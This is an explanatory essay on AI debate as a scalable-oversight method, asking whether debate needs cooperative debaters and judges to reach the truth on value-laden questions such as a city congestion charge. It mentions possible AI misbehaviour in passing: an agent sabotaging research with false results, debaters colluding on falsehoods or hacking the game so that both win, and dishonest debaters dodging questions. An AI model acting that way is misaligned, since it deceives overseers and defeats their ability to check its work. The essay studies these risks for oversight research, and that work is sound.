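# Does AI debate need cooperative participants to reach the truth on value-laden questions?

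## How AI debate works and what cooperation could mean in it

AI debate is a method for supervising AI systems. Two systems argue for competing answers to a question, and a judge, who may be a person or a weaker AI model, reads the exchange and decides which answer is right. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed the method at OpenAI in *AI safety via debate* (2018), hoping that the true answer would win even when the debaters know far more than the judge. That hope is most plausible when the judge has no stake in the outcome. On political and moral questions, the judge has usually taken a side before the debate begins, and two skilled debaters might strengthen that view as easily as change it. Perhaps debate can still reach the truth on these questions if the debaters, the judge or both cooperate, but "cooperate" can mean several things, and the differences between them become clear once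 the protocol is described.

### Why supervisors need help

Developers train language models partly on human feedback. People score or compare a model's outputs, and training makes the high-scoring kinds of output more likely. This depends on people being able to tell good output from bad, and Irving and colleagues describe where that ability ends. People can demonstrate some tasks and can recognise success at others they cannot perform, such as a robot's backflip. On harder tasks, an answer's flaws may be too subtle for a person to find, even with an explanation. A second AI system could point out the flaws, but its criticisms may be wrong in ways the person cannot see either, so they need criticism too, and so on. Irving and colleagues propose to end this regress with debate, in which two systems attack each other's statements until the person knows enough to decide.

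Researchers use the term scalable oversight for the general problem of how people, or weaker models, can supervise systems that know more than they do. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) gives the example of an autonomous agent that completes a research project in quantitative social science, which even an expert would find very hard to judge directly. In *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025) imagine an agent inside an AI company that works alone for perhaps twelve hours and produces something like a research paper, the equivalent of one or two weeks of human labour. They worry that such an agent could sabotage the research by producing false results, and people can't check for this by redoing that much work every twelve hours.

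### One debate, step by step

In the 2018 protocol, two debaters receive a question and each states an answer. They then make short statements, up to a fixed limit. The judge reads the whole exchange and names a winner, following an instruction such as to pick the debater who said the most useful true thing. The verdict determines a zero-sum reward, in which one debater gains exactly what the other loses, so each has a motive to expose the other's mistakes.

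Irving and Askell (2019), in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, illustrate debate with an example in which someone asks an AI assistant where to go on holiday. This person acts as judge, and has tastes and hunches but knows little about most destinations. One debater, Red, answers Alaska, and the other, Blue, answers Bali. Red objects that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali. Blue replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. Red has no further objection, and Bali wins.

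A judge who stopped the debate after the opening answers might have picked Bali without considering the passport. Stopping one statement later, the same judge would have picked Alaska without knowing about the faster service. Irving and colleagues therefore let a debate continue until the debater who is behind no longer expects another statement to change the judge's mind and resigns, even if the judge feels sure earlier.

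The holiday debate could have gone differently. Red might have said that Bali is far too hot, and Blue that the judge prefers too hot to too cold. Red might then have said that Alaska is pleasantly warm in summer, and Blue that it is January, so Red would have lost again. All the possible exchanges form a branching tree, and a transcript follows one path through it. If Red is good at the game and chose the passport as its best line of attack, the failure of that line is evidence that the others would have failed too. A short transcript can therefore stand in for an argument too large for anyone to read. This works only if the debaters are good at picking their best lines and roughly equal in strength, since a much stronger debater could get away with claims its opponent can't refute.

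The second version of the holiday case depends partly on what the judge likes. The judge is the authority on that, and nobody else has to live with the choice. But when the question is what a city or country should do, others must live with the result, so the fact that a conclusion suits the judge does little to show that it is right.

Debate designs differ in whether the debaters take turns or write simultaneously. If they take turns, the second speaker can answer what the first has just said, which may give one of them an advantage. If they write simultaneously, each sees only the earlier rounds. Irving and colleagues suggested simultaneous statements as a remedy, but warned that the game might then be noisier and harder for the systems to learn. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) uses simultaneous openings and then turns. *Humans Correct Their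 Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) uses simultaneous statements throughout, with three per debater of at most 100 words each.

Verdicts can also be graded. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) have an AI judge vote eight times on each exchange. If six votes favour the first debater, it receives 0.75 and its opponent 0.25. The two rewards always add up to 1.

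These rewards matter because debate is primarily a way to train a system. After training, the system can give its answer with no opponent present. It has learned to produce whatever persuaded the judges, so a judge's weakness for one sort of argument can still affect the system's answers after the debates have ended.

### The bet on refutation

The method assumes, as Irving and colleagues state outright, that in a debate "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". One of their examples shows why this might be true. Suppose a debater, Alice, states how many prime numbers there are below some enormous number. The judge cannot count them. Alice's opponent, Bob, thinks the figure is false, so Alice must also give the count for each half of the range. If the total is false, at least one of these counts must be false too, and Bob says which. Alice then splits that half, and they continue until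 the dispute concerns a single number, which the judge can test. For a range of 2ⁿ numbers, this takes about *n* rounds. Alice has to supply a new false figure in each round, while Bob only has to identify it.

The argument has a general version in complexity theory, the branch of computer science that sorts problems by the resources needed to solve them. In this version, the judge is a fast procedure H that returns yes or no. Alone, the judge can answer only questions that H settles directly. With one adviser, the judge can also confirm an answer to a question *q* if some convincing evidence *x* exists, written ∃x H(q, x). With an opponent added, the condition becomes ∃x ∀y H(q, x, y), meaning that Alice has a statement *x* that survives every reply *y* Bob could make. More rounds add more alternations of "there is" and "for every". If the number of rounds can grow polynomially with the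 size of the question, perfectly played debate can settle every problem in the class PSPACE, which contains the problems a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes.

Irving and colleagues call this an analogy, and it depends heavily on H. The judge in the theorem never errs at the final step, and in the prime-counting game that step is arithmetic. A debate about fairness may narrow just as neatly to a premise that one judge finds obvious and another repugnant.

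The assumption that lying is the harder task can also fail when the judge is unbiased. Buhl and colleagues describe obfuscated arguments, which contain a flaw that neither debater could feasibly locate. Under the classic rules, a debater loses by failing to identify a flaw in the opponent's argument, so a dishonest debater can use an obfuscated argument to force at least a draw. They hope to solve this with a revised protocol in which one debater breaks a claim into subclaims and the other assigns a probability to each. Researchers therefore have to establish whether lying is harder for each setting, kind of question and kind of judge.

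### Consultancy, the usual comparison

Researchers test whether the opponent in a debate adds anything by having a single adviser argue to the judge instead. Michael and colleagues named this setup consultancy. The adviser argues for one of two answers, with an equal chance that it is right or wrong, and the judge asks questions and then decides. Michael and colleagues doubled the adviser's word limit so that the judge would read as much argument per round as in a debate.

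In consultancy, the adviser must defend a falsehood half the time. Michael and colleagues intend this benchmark as the worst case of training on human feedback, in which the people giving feedback cannot tell true from false, so the model learns to sound truthful whether or not it is. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that a person deciding whether to accept one model's answer is in much the same position as the judge in consultancy. But an ordinary chatbot's answer isn't picked by a coin toss, so Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, add "open" versions, in which the adviser, or one of the two debaters, argues for the answer it chooses itself.

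They also caution that the coin toss probably makes consultancy a weak baseline. Judges who do better with debate than with consultancy may still do no better than they would alone, so an experiment also needs a condition in which judges decide unaided. Consultancy carries another risk on political questions, where a consultant that has worked out which side the judge is on can argue for that side unopposed. In a debate, the opposing debater at least has a reason to object.

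### What "cooperative" could mean

Debaters might cooperate by sharing a goal. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) builds a protocol on this idea. Two AI advisers begin with different answers. At each turn they look for the crux, the premise or step on which the disagreement depends, and each then keeps its answer or adopts the other's. If they converge, the judge has one agreed answer to verify; if not, a narrower dispute remains. Jiang and colleagues contrast this with debate in which each side must defend its opening answer to the end. The 2018 proposal by Irving and colleagues did not require that. Its debaters could choose their answers, and could even choose the same one, but they could not share a reward. Jiang and colleagues assume that advisers follow instructions and reason reliably, and they concede that a fundamentally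 dishonest model would threaten their protocol much as it threatens debate.

Debaters can be honest with the judge without sharing a goal, as when two barristers argue for opposite verdicts and neither misstates the evidence. They can also share a goal and still be dishonest, like two salesmen from the same firm who mislead a customer. In the 2018 design, competition is meant to produce honesty, because a debater that expects to be exposed has a reason not to lie. Buhl and colleagues turn this into a formal requirement that no dishonest answer may score higher than an honest one when both debaters play their best responses. Many experiments assign the answers, so one debater has to argue for a falsehood. Irving and colleagues recommended this for games between people, since human players might tell the truth simply because they are inclined to, which would make the protocol look better than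 it is.

The judge can also cooperate, by changing sides when shown good reasons. This is different from being easy to move, since a judge who always agrees with the last speaker is no use. Irving and Askell suggest that debate might still reach unbiased results with a judge who is "biased but willing to adjust". With a judge who gladly accepts whatever reinforces an ethical bias, they suggest, the result could be more biased than the judge was at the start. Their intuition is that debate amplifies the qualities a judge already has, and that it works above some threshold of judging ability and fails below it.

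The 2018 paper had already raised this difficulty, calling it belief bias, the tendency to judge an argument by whether one believes its conclusion. If Alice opens with a falsehood that the judge already accepts, Bob's refutation may rest on premises that both debaters know are true but the judge rejects. Irving, writing later about the UK AI Security Institute's work, still counts systematic human error as a weak point of debate. The institute's *Cognitive Science* research agenda lists "moral blind spots" as a source of such error, along with idiosyncratic prior beliefs and limited attention.

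Whether debate needs cooperative participants is therefore three questions, which may have different answers. In effect, the original proposal requires neither a shared goal nor debaters who are honest by nature. It does require a cooperative judge, but openly raises doubts about whether people can fill that role.

### Plain facts, politicised facts and values

How much the judge's willingness to change sides matters depends on what the debate is about. A plain factual question has a checkable answer that nobody objects to. In a game that Irving and colleagues devised, two players see a photograph hidden from the judge, and one says it shows a cat while the other says it shows a dog. Each may reveal a single pixel, which is the only part of the debate that cannot be a lie. The judge has no reason to prefer either answer, and so loses nothing by being willing to change sides.

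A politicised factual question also has a checkable answer, but people's beliefs about it divide along political or group lines. One example is whether human activity has caused most of the recent warming of the climate. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman and colleagues (2025) presented contested factual claims to judges with mainstream beliefs and judges with sceptical ones. Experimenters can still score these judges' verdicts against an answer key, an independently established correct answer, so they can tell whether a judge who was reluctant to accept the truth moved towards it or away from it.

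The answer to a value-laden question depends partly on what matters and how much. Irving and Askell give the example of an employer who must decide from a résumé whether to call an applicant back. The decision depends on facts, but also on how much weight the employer should give to experience, promise or need, and there is no answer key showing which applicants deserved a call. Most people would agree that the applicant's name should not affect the answer, so an experimenter can still partly check debate by putting different names on the same résumé and seeing whether debate leads the judge to treat them alike.

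Researchers disagree about whether debate should be used for value-laden questions. Kenton and colleagues (2026) include "navigating subjective value judgments and tradeoffs" among the tasks that most need this kind of oversight, because there are no correct labels to train on. Buhl and colleagues leave value judgements out of their safety argument and keep to questions on which they expect people to have less systematic bias. *AI safety via debate* (2018), OpenAI's public announcement of the method, called for tests on value-laden questions with biased judges. The accompanying paper acknowledged that a reader could believe in debate for cats and dogs but doubt it for complex moral questions, and raised the question "will humans be convincible away from initially wrong moral sentiments?" Calling a moral sentiment "wrong" assumes that it can be measured against something other than the judge's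 own opinion.

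## What a correct answer to a value-laden question could be

Debate can reach the truth on a value-laden question only if the question has a correct answer. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) gives examples of the questions people hope to put to debaters: the solution to a system of equations, where to have dinner, and which of two immigration policies is more socially beneficial. The solution to the equations does not depend on the judge's preferences. It is much harder to say what would make an answer about immigration correct, and until someone does, nobody can tell whether a debate about it has succeeded.

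Suppose a judge reads a debate about whether a city should charge drivers for entering the centre on weekdays, and concludes that it should. That verdict might be correct because it matches a moral fact, because the judge would still endorse it after long reflection, or because everyone affected could accept it. Or there may be no single correct verdict, and the most an answer could offer is an accurate picture of why people disagree.

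### A moral fact that holds whatever anyone thinks

Moral realists hold that some actions are right or wrong independently of anyone's opinion. If so, the charge could be justified even if every resident thought otherwise, and debate succeeds when its verdict matches the moral fact. Moral relativists reply that no list of values is valid across all cultures. *Against Coercion* (2026) says that the main ethical theories propose different lists and use incompatible principles to decide what belongs on them, but that this doesn't prove there are no real values. People disagreed for centuries about how diseases spread, even though there was a correct answer.

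Even a convinced moral realist would struggle to score a debate this way, because there is no agreed list of moral facts to compare the verdict with. In *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, Irving and Askell set the philosophical question aside for this reason, saying that goodness in this sense "is not yet available as a target for AI training". An experimenter could instead pick one moral theory and test whether debate leads judges to its conclusions. But *Position* (2026), a paper on how researchers evaluate moral reasoning in AI, finds no shared data for that either, because existing resources do not systematically record which principles a given theory endorses or how they apply in different contexts.

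If realism is true, nearly all judges could also be wrong in the same way. A debate ends when it reaches something the judge accepts, so if judges share a moral blind spot, even perfectly played debates could reproduce it.

### What this judge would conclude after long reflection

Irving and Askell's working definition of a correct answer is reflective equilibrium, which *Justice After Identity* (2026) traces to the philosopher John Rawls. In Rawls's method, a person compares judgements about particular cases with general principles and revises whichever seems weaker until the two fit together. *Wide Reflective Equilibrium in LLM Alignment* (2025) likens this method to training loops in which a model produces an answer, criticises it and revises it.

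Irving and Askell define the correct answer as the one the judge would give if they had all the knowledge in the world, could think for as long as necessary, and had their biases pointed out in a way that helped them avoid those biases. For example, a resident might oppose the charge because she wrongly believes that most people drive into the centre. If she would support it once she knew that most take the bus and had thought the matter through, then "yes" is the correct answer for her, and a debate that leads her to it has succeeded.

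The correct answer for one judge may not be correct for another. Irving and Askell expect individuals and cultures to still disagree about what is good even at reflective equilibrium, so debate could lead one judge to "yes" and another to "no" on the same question and succeed in both cases.

Much of the mathematics of debate rests on a similar idea. According to *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026), researchers usually assume that people's true preferences are a function *f* that is hard for people to compute but easy for an AI. In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) consider tasks such as drafting a contract, where human judgement defines what counts as correct. They prove that, under certain assumptions, debate can verify any solution that very extensive human reflection could verify, using a fixed number of human judgements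 however long the reasoning is.

Their theory allows some noise in human judgements. The full procedure that the debate stands in for must answer "yes" with a probability above 2/3 when "yes" is correct, and below 1/3 when it isn't. If the case for the charge depended entirely on a judgement on which people split evenly, the probability of a "yes" would be about 1/2, and the theorem would not cover it.

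Real people may not have a reflective equilibrium. Irving and Askell cite the economist Robert Sugden's objection that a human being is not a perfectly rational agent trapped inside an error-prone psychology. If the order in which the resident hears the arguments affects what she finally concludes, debate has no single answer to approximate.

When a decision belongs to many people, it is also unclear how to combine their judgments. Irving told the Future of Life Institute's *AI Alignment Podcast* (2019) that he didn't know whether each person should reach reflective equilibrium before a vote, or whether people should vote on who won the debate. The first option could be disastrous if the process goes badly for the person it relies on. The second can produce an inconsistent result even when every voter is consistent. Suppose one councillor thinks that the charge would cut pollution and that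 this would justify it. A second thinks it would cut pollution but that this would not justify it. A third thinks it would not cut pollution, but that doing so would justify it. Two of the three accept each premise, but only one supports the charge.

### What everyone affected could accept

The philosopher Jürgen Habermas ties correctness to agreement between people. The central principle of his theory, discourse ethics, is that a norm is valid only if everyone concerned could agree to it as participants in a practical discourse (Habermas, 1998).

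The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jürgen Habermas* entry gives the main rules for what Habermas calls "discourse". Anyone able to speak and act may take part, question or introduce any assertion, and express their attitudes, desires and needs, free from coercion. Participants must also assert only what they believe. A second principle specifies what they must be able to accept: the foreseeable consequences and side effects of everyone following the norm, for each person's interests and values.

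By this standard, the charge is right only if bus passengers, shopkeepers and the drivers who would have to pay could all freely accept it. Majority support would not be enough. *Justice After Identity* similarly warns that a system can reflect majority values while imposing serious burdens on minorities.

Habermas's account gives cooperation the largest role of the four. He distinguishes communicative action, in which people seek agreement by offering reasons, from strategic action, in which they try to influence others for their own ends. A debater rewarded for winning the judge's vote is acting strategically, and one assigned to defend an answer it believes is false has to break the sincerity rule. His account still allows competition, since he describes argument as a search for truth organised like a competition for better arguments. His principle also concerns what people *could* agree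 to, and two insincere debaters might still help a judge work that out, just as a trial can establish what happened even if neither barrister wanted it known.

But the judge would then need to consider the charge from the position of absent people. Habermas has to let participants imagine themselves in the place of others, because those affected may include people not yet born. Critics object that if a few people can imagine everyone else's part, real dialogue has little advantage over one person reasoning alone.

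Habermas hoped to justify his second principle by deriving it logically from the rules of argument, but according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, almost none of his followers or critics think the derivation works. He requires universal agreement only on questions of justice. Whether residents want a quieter city is what he calls an ethical question, one about the good life for a particular community. A congestion charge raises both kinds of question, and many critics doubt that he can separate them.

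### A map of the disagreement

If there is no single answer, debate could still show people where and why they disagree. *Why They Disagree* (2025), a study of opinions about AI risk, argues that this can help undecided members of the public, even if the opponents never agree.

Stieger, Terberger and colleagues (2026), in *TruthSplit*, built a system for this purpose. It extracts the claims and premises from an argument and examines them from up to three of six worldviews, which include libertarian, religious-conservative and communist ones. They use the term conditional validity for the idea that a conclusion may hold under one set of values, assumptions and definitions but not under another. The system sorts disagreements into four types:

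- assumption gaps, where people rely on different factual or moral assumptions
- definition differences, where they use the same word in different senses
- priority differences, where they share values but rank them differently
- value conflicts, such as liberty against equality.

The system does not determine who is right. Success here means that the map is accurate, which is also hard to establish. When three philosophy students rated how much each of 16 dimensions mattered to each worldview, their ratings had a correlation of only 0.33 with the system's scores. The students also differed from one another by five points or more, on a ten-point scale, in 39% of cases. Another 52 people rated the analysis of disagreements as easy to understand, at 4.07 out of 5 on average, but Stieger and colleagues did not test whether it was correct.

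### The charge as a debate tree

A useful map must separate disagreements that evidence could settle from those it could not. In the invented example below, Alice argues for the congestion charge and Bob argues against it. Each row is one branch of the tree of possible debates.

| Alice | Bob | Where the branch ends | Can the judge check it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic will fall. | It will only move to the ring road. | Vehicle counts from a trial | Yes, if there has been a trial |
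| Few low-paid workers drive in. | Thousands do, for early shifts. | A figure in the city's travel survey | Yes |
| The charge is fair, because those who cause the jams pay. | It is unfair, because it takes more of a cleaner's wage than a lawyer's. | Two meanings of "fair" | Only whether each claim is true in its own sense |
| Small savings of time for many people matter more. | Large losses for a few poor people matter more. | The weight given to the worst-off | No |
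| A quieter centre justifies limits on driving. | People should be free to use public roads. | A conflict between values | No |

In the first two branches, as in the prime-counting game, each exchange brings the debaters closer to something the judge can look up. In the third, the judge cannot look up the true meaning of "fair", but can notice if a debater changes the word's meaning partway through an argument.

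The fourth branch includes facts as well as a difference of values. Suppose both debaters agree that the charge would save 20,000 bus passengers four minutes a day each, 80,000 minutes in total, and that 2,000 low-paid workers would have to give up driving and lose 30 minutes a day each, 60,000 minutes in total. If every minute counts equally, the charge has a net benefit. If a minute lost by one of these workers counts *w* times as much as a minute gained by a passenger, the charge has a net benefit only when 60,000*w* is less than 80,000, which means *w* must be below 4/3. The debaters have narrowed a vague dispute about fairness to a fairly precise question about *w*, but the judge can't learn from a survey what *w* should be.

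Even this depends on adding the gains and losses together. In *AI safety via debate*, Irving and colleagues explain that a debater can summarise many considerations and let the opponent challenge any part of the summary. They say this works perfectly when the considerations combine by a simple operation such as addition, but are unsure whether it works in general. A judge might think that no number of four-minute savings could make up for one person losing a job, in which case no suitable *w* exists.

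*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) makes a related point about research tasks. Current protocols assume that one person can judge each small part of a task clearly and correctly, but experts will continue to disagree about some parts. Splitting up the task still helps if the parts are easier to judge than the whole. "How much worse is it for a poor worker to lose half an hour?" is narrower than "Should the city charge drivers?", but it may not be any easier to judge.

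A judge could also reach a verdict without considering the values. Under the 2018 rules, a debater can win by exposing one flaw in the opponent's case, even if the opponent made several arguments. If Bob exaggerates the number of low-paid drivers and Alice produces the survey, Alice wins, although the charge might still be wrong for someone who gives enough weight to the workers who do drive. A stronger Bob would have avoided the exaggeration and argued about how much weight those workers deserve. The verdict is therefore informative about values only if the debaters are good enough to choose the arguments that matter most.

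### Admitting ignorance, conditional verdicts and waiting

Irving and colleagues, who proposed debate, never expected it to settle every question. They wanted judges to reward a debater who admits ignorance and argues successfully that the ignorance is justified. In their holiday example, Alice could say that Bali and Alaska are too dissimilar to compare. To defeat this claim, Bob would have to find an advantage of Bali that isn't offset by some advantage of Alaska that the judge considers incomparable. In the podcast interview, Irving extended the idea to ethics. He said that where people disagree too much to give a reliable answer, a debater should be able to win by admitting that nobody knows it yet.

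A losing debater could try to escape by claiming that people will never agree on the question, but would have to defend that claim like any other. When Alice produces the travel survey, Bob could say that fairness is a matter of opinion. Alice can answer that they were disputing how many low-paid workers drive, and that the survey settles it. If Bob then says that the answer depends on how much those workers matter, Alice can test that too. Suppose the survey shows that only 500 of them would have to stop driving. They would lose 15,000 minutes between them, so *w* would have to exceed five before the charge did more harm than good. Bob would then have to argue that a reasonable person could weight their time that heavily.

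This reply is strongest where the plea has a factual part. In Irving and colleagues' formal example, two debaters must assess a game within 100 moves. Alice claims that the game will take too long to resolve, then tries to prolong it while Bob tries to win. If Bob wins in time, the claim was false. The claim that two values are incomparable has no equally clean test, so the judge has to decide whether the plea is good. A judge who was about to hear an unwelcome conclusion might accept it too readily. Irving and colleagues expect that researchers would notice if debaters pleaded ignorance so often that debate became useless. But researchers might not notice the opposite failure, in which a debater answers confidently when it should have admitted ignorance, and its opponent can't win by pointing that out.

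Debaters can sometimes give an answer between a verdict and "I don't know". Irving and Askell want trained models to express disagreement where no reliable answer is available, and a conditional verdict is one way to do this. For the original figures, it would be "yes if *w* is below 4/3, otherwise no". The council learns more from this than from "people disagree", and either debater can still challenge the numbers. Irving and Askell also suggest looking for an action that is reasonable whichever side is right. For example, people with very different values of *w* might support the charge if the city exempted workers who have no practical alternative to driving and the buses still ran faster.

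When no such action exists, Irving and Askell would have the AI system do nothing and let people deliberate further. They acknowledge that this isn't always possible, since a driver whose brakes have failed must swerve one way or the other. But they believe that, for long-term safety, waiting is usually a safe option and leaves people no worse off than if they had no powerful AI. In the Future of Life Institute interview, Irving called it "a very strong assumption about the world" that certain ethical decisions can safely wait.

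The assumption is more plausible for the long-term future of humanity than for a city's traffic. Even if waiting is safe, it favors Bob, because drivers continue to enter for free while the council deliberates, which is what he was arguing for. He therefore has a reason to plead ignorance even when Alice has the better case, unless the rules reward a successful plea less than a win.

### Why experimenters prefer an answer key

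Debate is meant for questions that have no other source of truth. Irving and Askell point out that if such a source existed, developers could train models on it directly. But without one, nobody can measure whether debate gave the right answer. They therefore recommend starting with questions whose answers the experimenters know but the judge does not.

Experimenters can move closer to value-laden questions and still have a standard of success in two ways. They can use a partial answer key, as in the résumé test, where the applicant's name should make no difference. For the congestion charge, an experimenter could vary which political party proposed it and see whether the verdict changed. They can also find two experts who agree on an answer and have one argue against it. Irving and Askell tried this informally with a question about quantum computing that has no proven answer, and every judge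 identified the debater who was lying. They offer this as an illustration, not as data. For a moral question, the method would show only that debate favours what those two experts believe.

Reflective equilibrium might also have a rough substitute. Irving and Askell suggest that one way to identify good judges is to compare their verdicts with those of people who had more time to think. The same comparison could show whether a short debate moves people towards the conclusions they would reach after a week of study, although a week falls far short of unlimited reflection.

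Most experiments have used questions with answer keys. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025) uses subjective questions instead, and observes that an answer key makes lying equivalent to defending the wrong answer. That equivalence does not hold in the fourth and fifth branches of the charge debate, where Alice and Bob could both be honest, or could both misstate how much support their values have.

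When a question has an answer key, the branches of the argument also necessarily end in facts. Good results on such questions show that judges can follow an argument to something checkable, but not that debate helps anyone weigh a worker's half-hour against a passenger's four minutes. These questions also do not properly test a debater's plea that nobody can know the answer, because that plea is never correct when every question in the experiment has a known answer. Michael and colleagues argue that debate can still be useful when it cannot verify some answers, provided that judges are well calibrated and do not become confidently wrong in ways that debaters can exploit. A fairer test would include some questions that the evidence leaves open, and would measure whether debaters who plead ignorance win on those questions and lose on the rest.

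## Why the debaters are rewarded for opposing each other

When a question has no answer key, developers can base the debaters' rewards only on the judge's decision, but they must still choose how to divide the reward. In *AI safety via debate* (2018), Irving, Christiano and Amodei give the whole reward to the winner. They concede that training systems to be as convincing as possible "sounds similar to training for deception". They considered rewarding both debaters whenever both are honest, but concluded that this would make the method worse.

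### What goes wrong if both debaters can win

One objection to rewarding debaters for honesty is that developers have no prior definition of honesty to put into the rule. In practice they would have to reward debaters for seeming honest to the judge, and two debaters could both get that reward by making consistent but false statements. Neither would gain by revealing that the statements are false, because both would lose the reward. Under the zero-sum rule, the debater that reveals it wins.

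In *Writeup*, an account of OpenAI's debate research in late 2019, Barnes, Christiano and colleagues compare this to paying a physicist based on how good the answers look to a layperson. A second physicist paid the same way could endorse the first one's mistakes.

A zero-sum reward also means that debaters who meet many times can't both gain by letting some of each other's falsehoods pass. Irving and colleagues say that remembering earlier debates therefore doesn't change optimal play. But they say a debater capable of hacking the software could change the game so that both sides win forever. Its opponent could win by reporting the attempt, but the researchers are uneasy about relying on that.

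A zero-sum reward does not require either debater to defend a falsehood or fool the judge, because both may choose the same answer. Irving and colleagues also suggest telling the judge to punish misleading statements that the opponent exposes, even if the original question then goes unanswered.

*When does debate help a weak judge?* tests a related design on code, logic and maths problems. One model proposes a solution, and a second model, the critic, chooses whether to agree with it. On these problems, judges who read only the solution and the critic's opening speech did as well as judges who also read rebuttals, so any help the critic gave came from its opening speech.

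### A small example

Suppose Alice and Bob must say how most people travel into the centre of the city that is considering a congestion charge. Most take the bus, but many residents believe that most drive. If nobody challenges the answer, the judge accepts the popular falsehood 80% of the time but the truth only 50% of the time.

First, suppose both debaters receive one point whenever the judge accepts an answer they both give. Each can expect 0.8 points from the falsehood and 0.5 from the truth, so both choose the falsehood.

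Now suppose that only the winner receives a point. If the debaters give the same answer, the judge must choose between them on something else, such as clarity, and two equally skilled debaters each win half the time. Bob can therefore expect 0.5 points if he repeats Alice's falsehood. If he says that most people take the bus, he wins whenever the judge rejects the falsehood. Challenging Alice earns him more points on average if the judge, after hearing both sides, accepts the falsehood less than half the time.

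| Reward and judge | Bob's expected points if he joins Alice in the falsehood | Bob's expected points for the truth |
|---|---|---|
| Shared reward | 0.8 | 0.5, if Alice also tells the truth |
| Zero-sum; the judge accepts the challenged falsehood 30% of the time | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| Zero-sum; a partisan judge accepts it 90% of the time | 0.5 | 0.1 |

Alice can make the same calculation. With the more open-minded judge, the falsehood would win her only 0.3 points against a truthful Bob, so both debaters end up telling the truth. With the partisan judge, both end up arguing for the falsehood. Colluding debaters would have chosen the same answer, but Alice and Bob reach it without colluding, and the judge sees two opponents agree.

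Developers would train debaters with many judges. Suppose a fraction *q* of the judges are partisan and the debaters can't tell which ones. On average, judges accept the challenged falsehood with probability 0.9*q* + 0.3(1 − *q*), which is below one half only if *q* is less than a third. If the debaters can tell who is partisan, their best strategy is to tell each partisan the falsehood, however rare partisans are. Rewarding debaters for opposing each other guards against collusion, but debate still needs judges who can be persuaded by good arguments.

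Irving and colleagues tested debate with a neutral judge, an image classifier they trained to recognise handwritten digits from six pixels. The classifier was right 59.4% of the time when the pixels were chosen at random. They then had one debater argue for the correct digit and another for a wrong one, with each choosing three pixels to reveal. The correct digit won 88.9% of the time, even though both debaters chose pixels only to win.

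That comparison does not show how much of the gain came from having an opponent, since a single adviser could also have chosen informative pixels. *Quantilized debate and consultancy in image environments* updates the experiment and compares debate with consultancy, in which a single adviser picks its own answer. With a judge that did not learn during the experiment, accuracy under consultancy fell as the adviser became more capable, while accuracy under debate stayed about the same. But debate barely beat a method with no advisers, which combined the judge's guesses from several random sets of pixels. Having an opponent seems to have protected the judge from manipulation more than it helped the judge work out the answer.

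### Lawyers, lobbyists and drug companies

Economists have long asked when a decision-maker can rely on people who want to influence the decision. Milgrom and Roberts (1985), in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, assume that information is verifiable, so that a party can withhold a document but cannot forge one. If the decision-maker thinks strategically and knows enough about the subject and the parties' aims, they may need to hear from only one party. For example, a judge who knows that a shopkeepers' association has commissioned a traffic survey can treat its silence as a sign that the survey went against it, so the association gains little by withholding the results.

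A naive judge would not draw this inference. Competition between the parties does not necessarily solve this problem, since they may all want to hide the same fact. But if their interests are sufficiently opposed, a fact that hurts one party helps another. That other party then has a reason to reveal it, so even a naive judge can decide well.

This result comes close to the 2018 argument for debate, but it requires evidence that the judge can verify. In the Future of Life Institute interview, Irving gave an example from an informal debate about quantum computing. A debater who misstates a technical definition loses as soon as the opponent points to Wikipedia. But a judge can't look up how much a poor worker's half-hour is worth. The judge must also believe genuine evidence. Milgrom and Roberts's result does not cover a judge who dismisses the city's travel survey as propaganda, because that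 judge is not naive in their sense.

The parties must also be able to expose each other. *Competition in Persuasion* (Gentzkow and Kamenica, 2011) shows why, using the example of two firms that each sell a drug. Each drug has a 20% chance of working well for a given patient, and each firm can publish information that tells patients whether its own drug will work for them. Half of the patients always buy whichever drug looks better. The rest buy it only if its chance of working well exceeds 50%.

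If neither firm publishes, each sells to 25% of patients. If both publish, each sells to 34%, because some of the cautious patients now buy. But a firm that publishes alone sells to 20%, while its rival sells to 40%. So neither firm publishes, although both would if they colluded. If each firm could also publish information about its rival's drug, full disclosure would be an equilibrium.

Gentzkow and Kamenica prove that competition is guaranteed to be at least as informative as collusion, whatever the parties want, if and only if each party could supply any additional information on its own. An AI debate comes close to meeting this condition if the debaters are equally able and can attack each other's claims, but not when an argument contains a flaw that the opponent cannot find.

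Their proof also assumes that nobody can drown out another party's information and that the parties start with the same beliefs. *A Theorem on Bayesian Updating* considers people who start with different beliefs, and identifies settings where having more parties supply information leaves a decision-maker worse off.

The drowning-out assumption failed in OpenAI's early experiments with human debaters. Barnes and colleagues gave them tricky physics problems and assigned one of them to defend a wrong answer. In free-form debates, the dishonest debater often ignored questions, pretended to misunderstand them, or steered the discussion away from weak points. Opposed interests did not stop this, so the researchers changed the rules. Each new round concerned one disputed claim from the round before. A debater could also question several copies of the opponent that could not communicate with each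 other. An opponent who had not settled the details of a false story in advance would probably contradict itself. If the debaters had been cooperating, asking for a straight answer might have been enough.

*Advocates* (Dewatripont and Tirole, 1999) gives a different argument for using advocates, based on effort. As Gentzkow and Kamenica summarise the model, an employer needs people to gather information, which takes effort, but cannot observe how hard they work and can base their pay only on the final decision. Two advocates with opposed interests then find more than one unbiased investigator would, or cost the employer less. An investigator who has found a point in favour may gain nothing by finding a point against that cancels it out, but an opposing advocate does. Developers who want a model to search hard for flaws face a similar problem, because they cannot easily see how hard it has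 searched. The argument loses its force where searching takes little effort or where the employer can check the effort directly.

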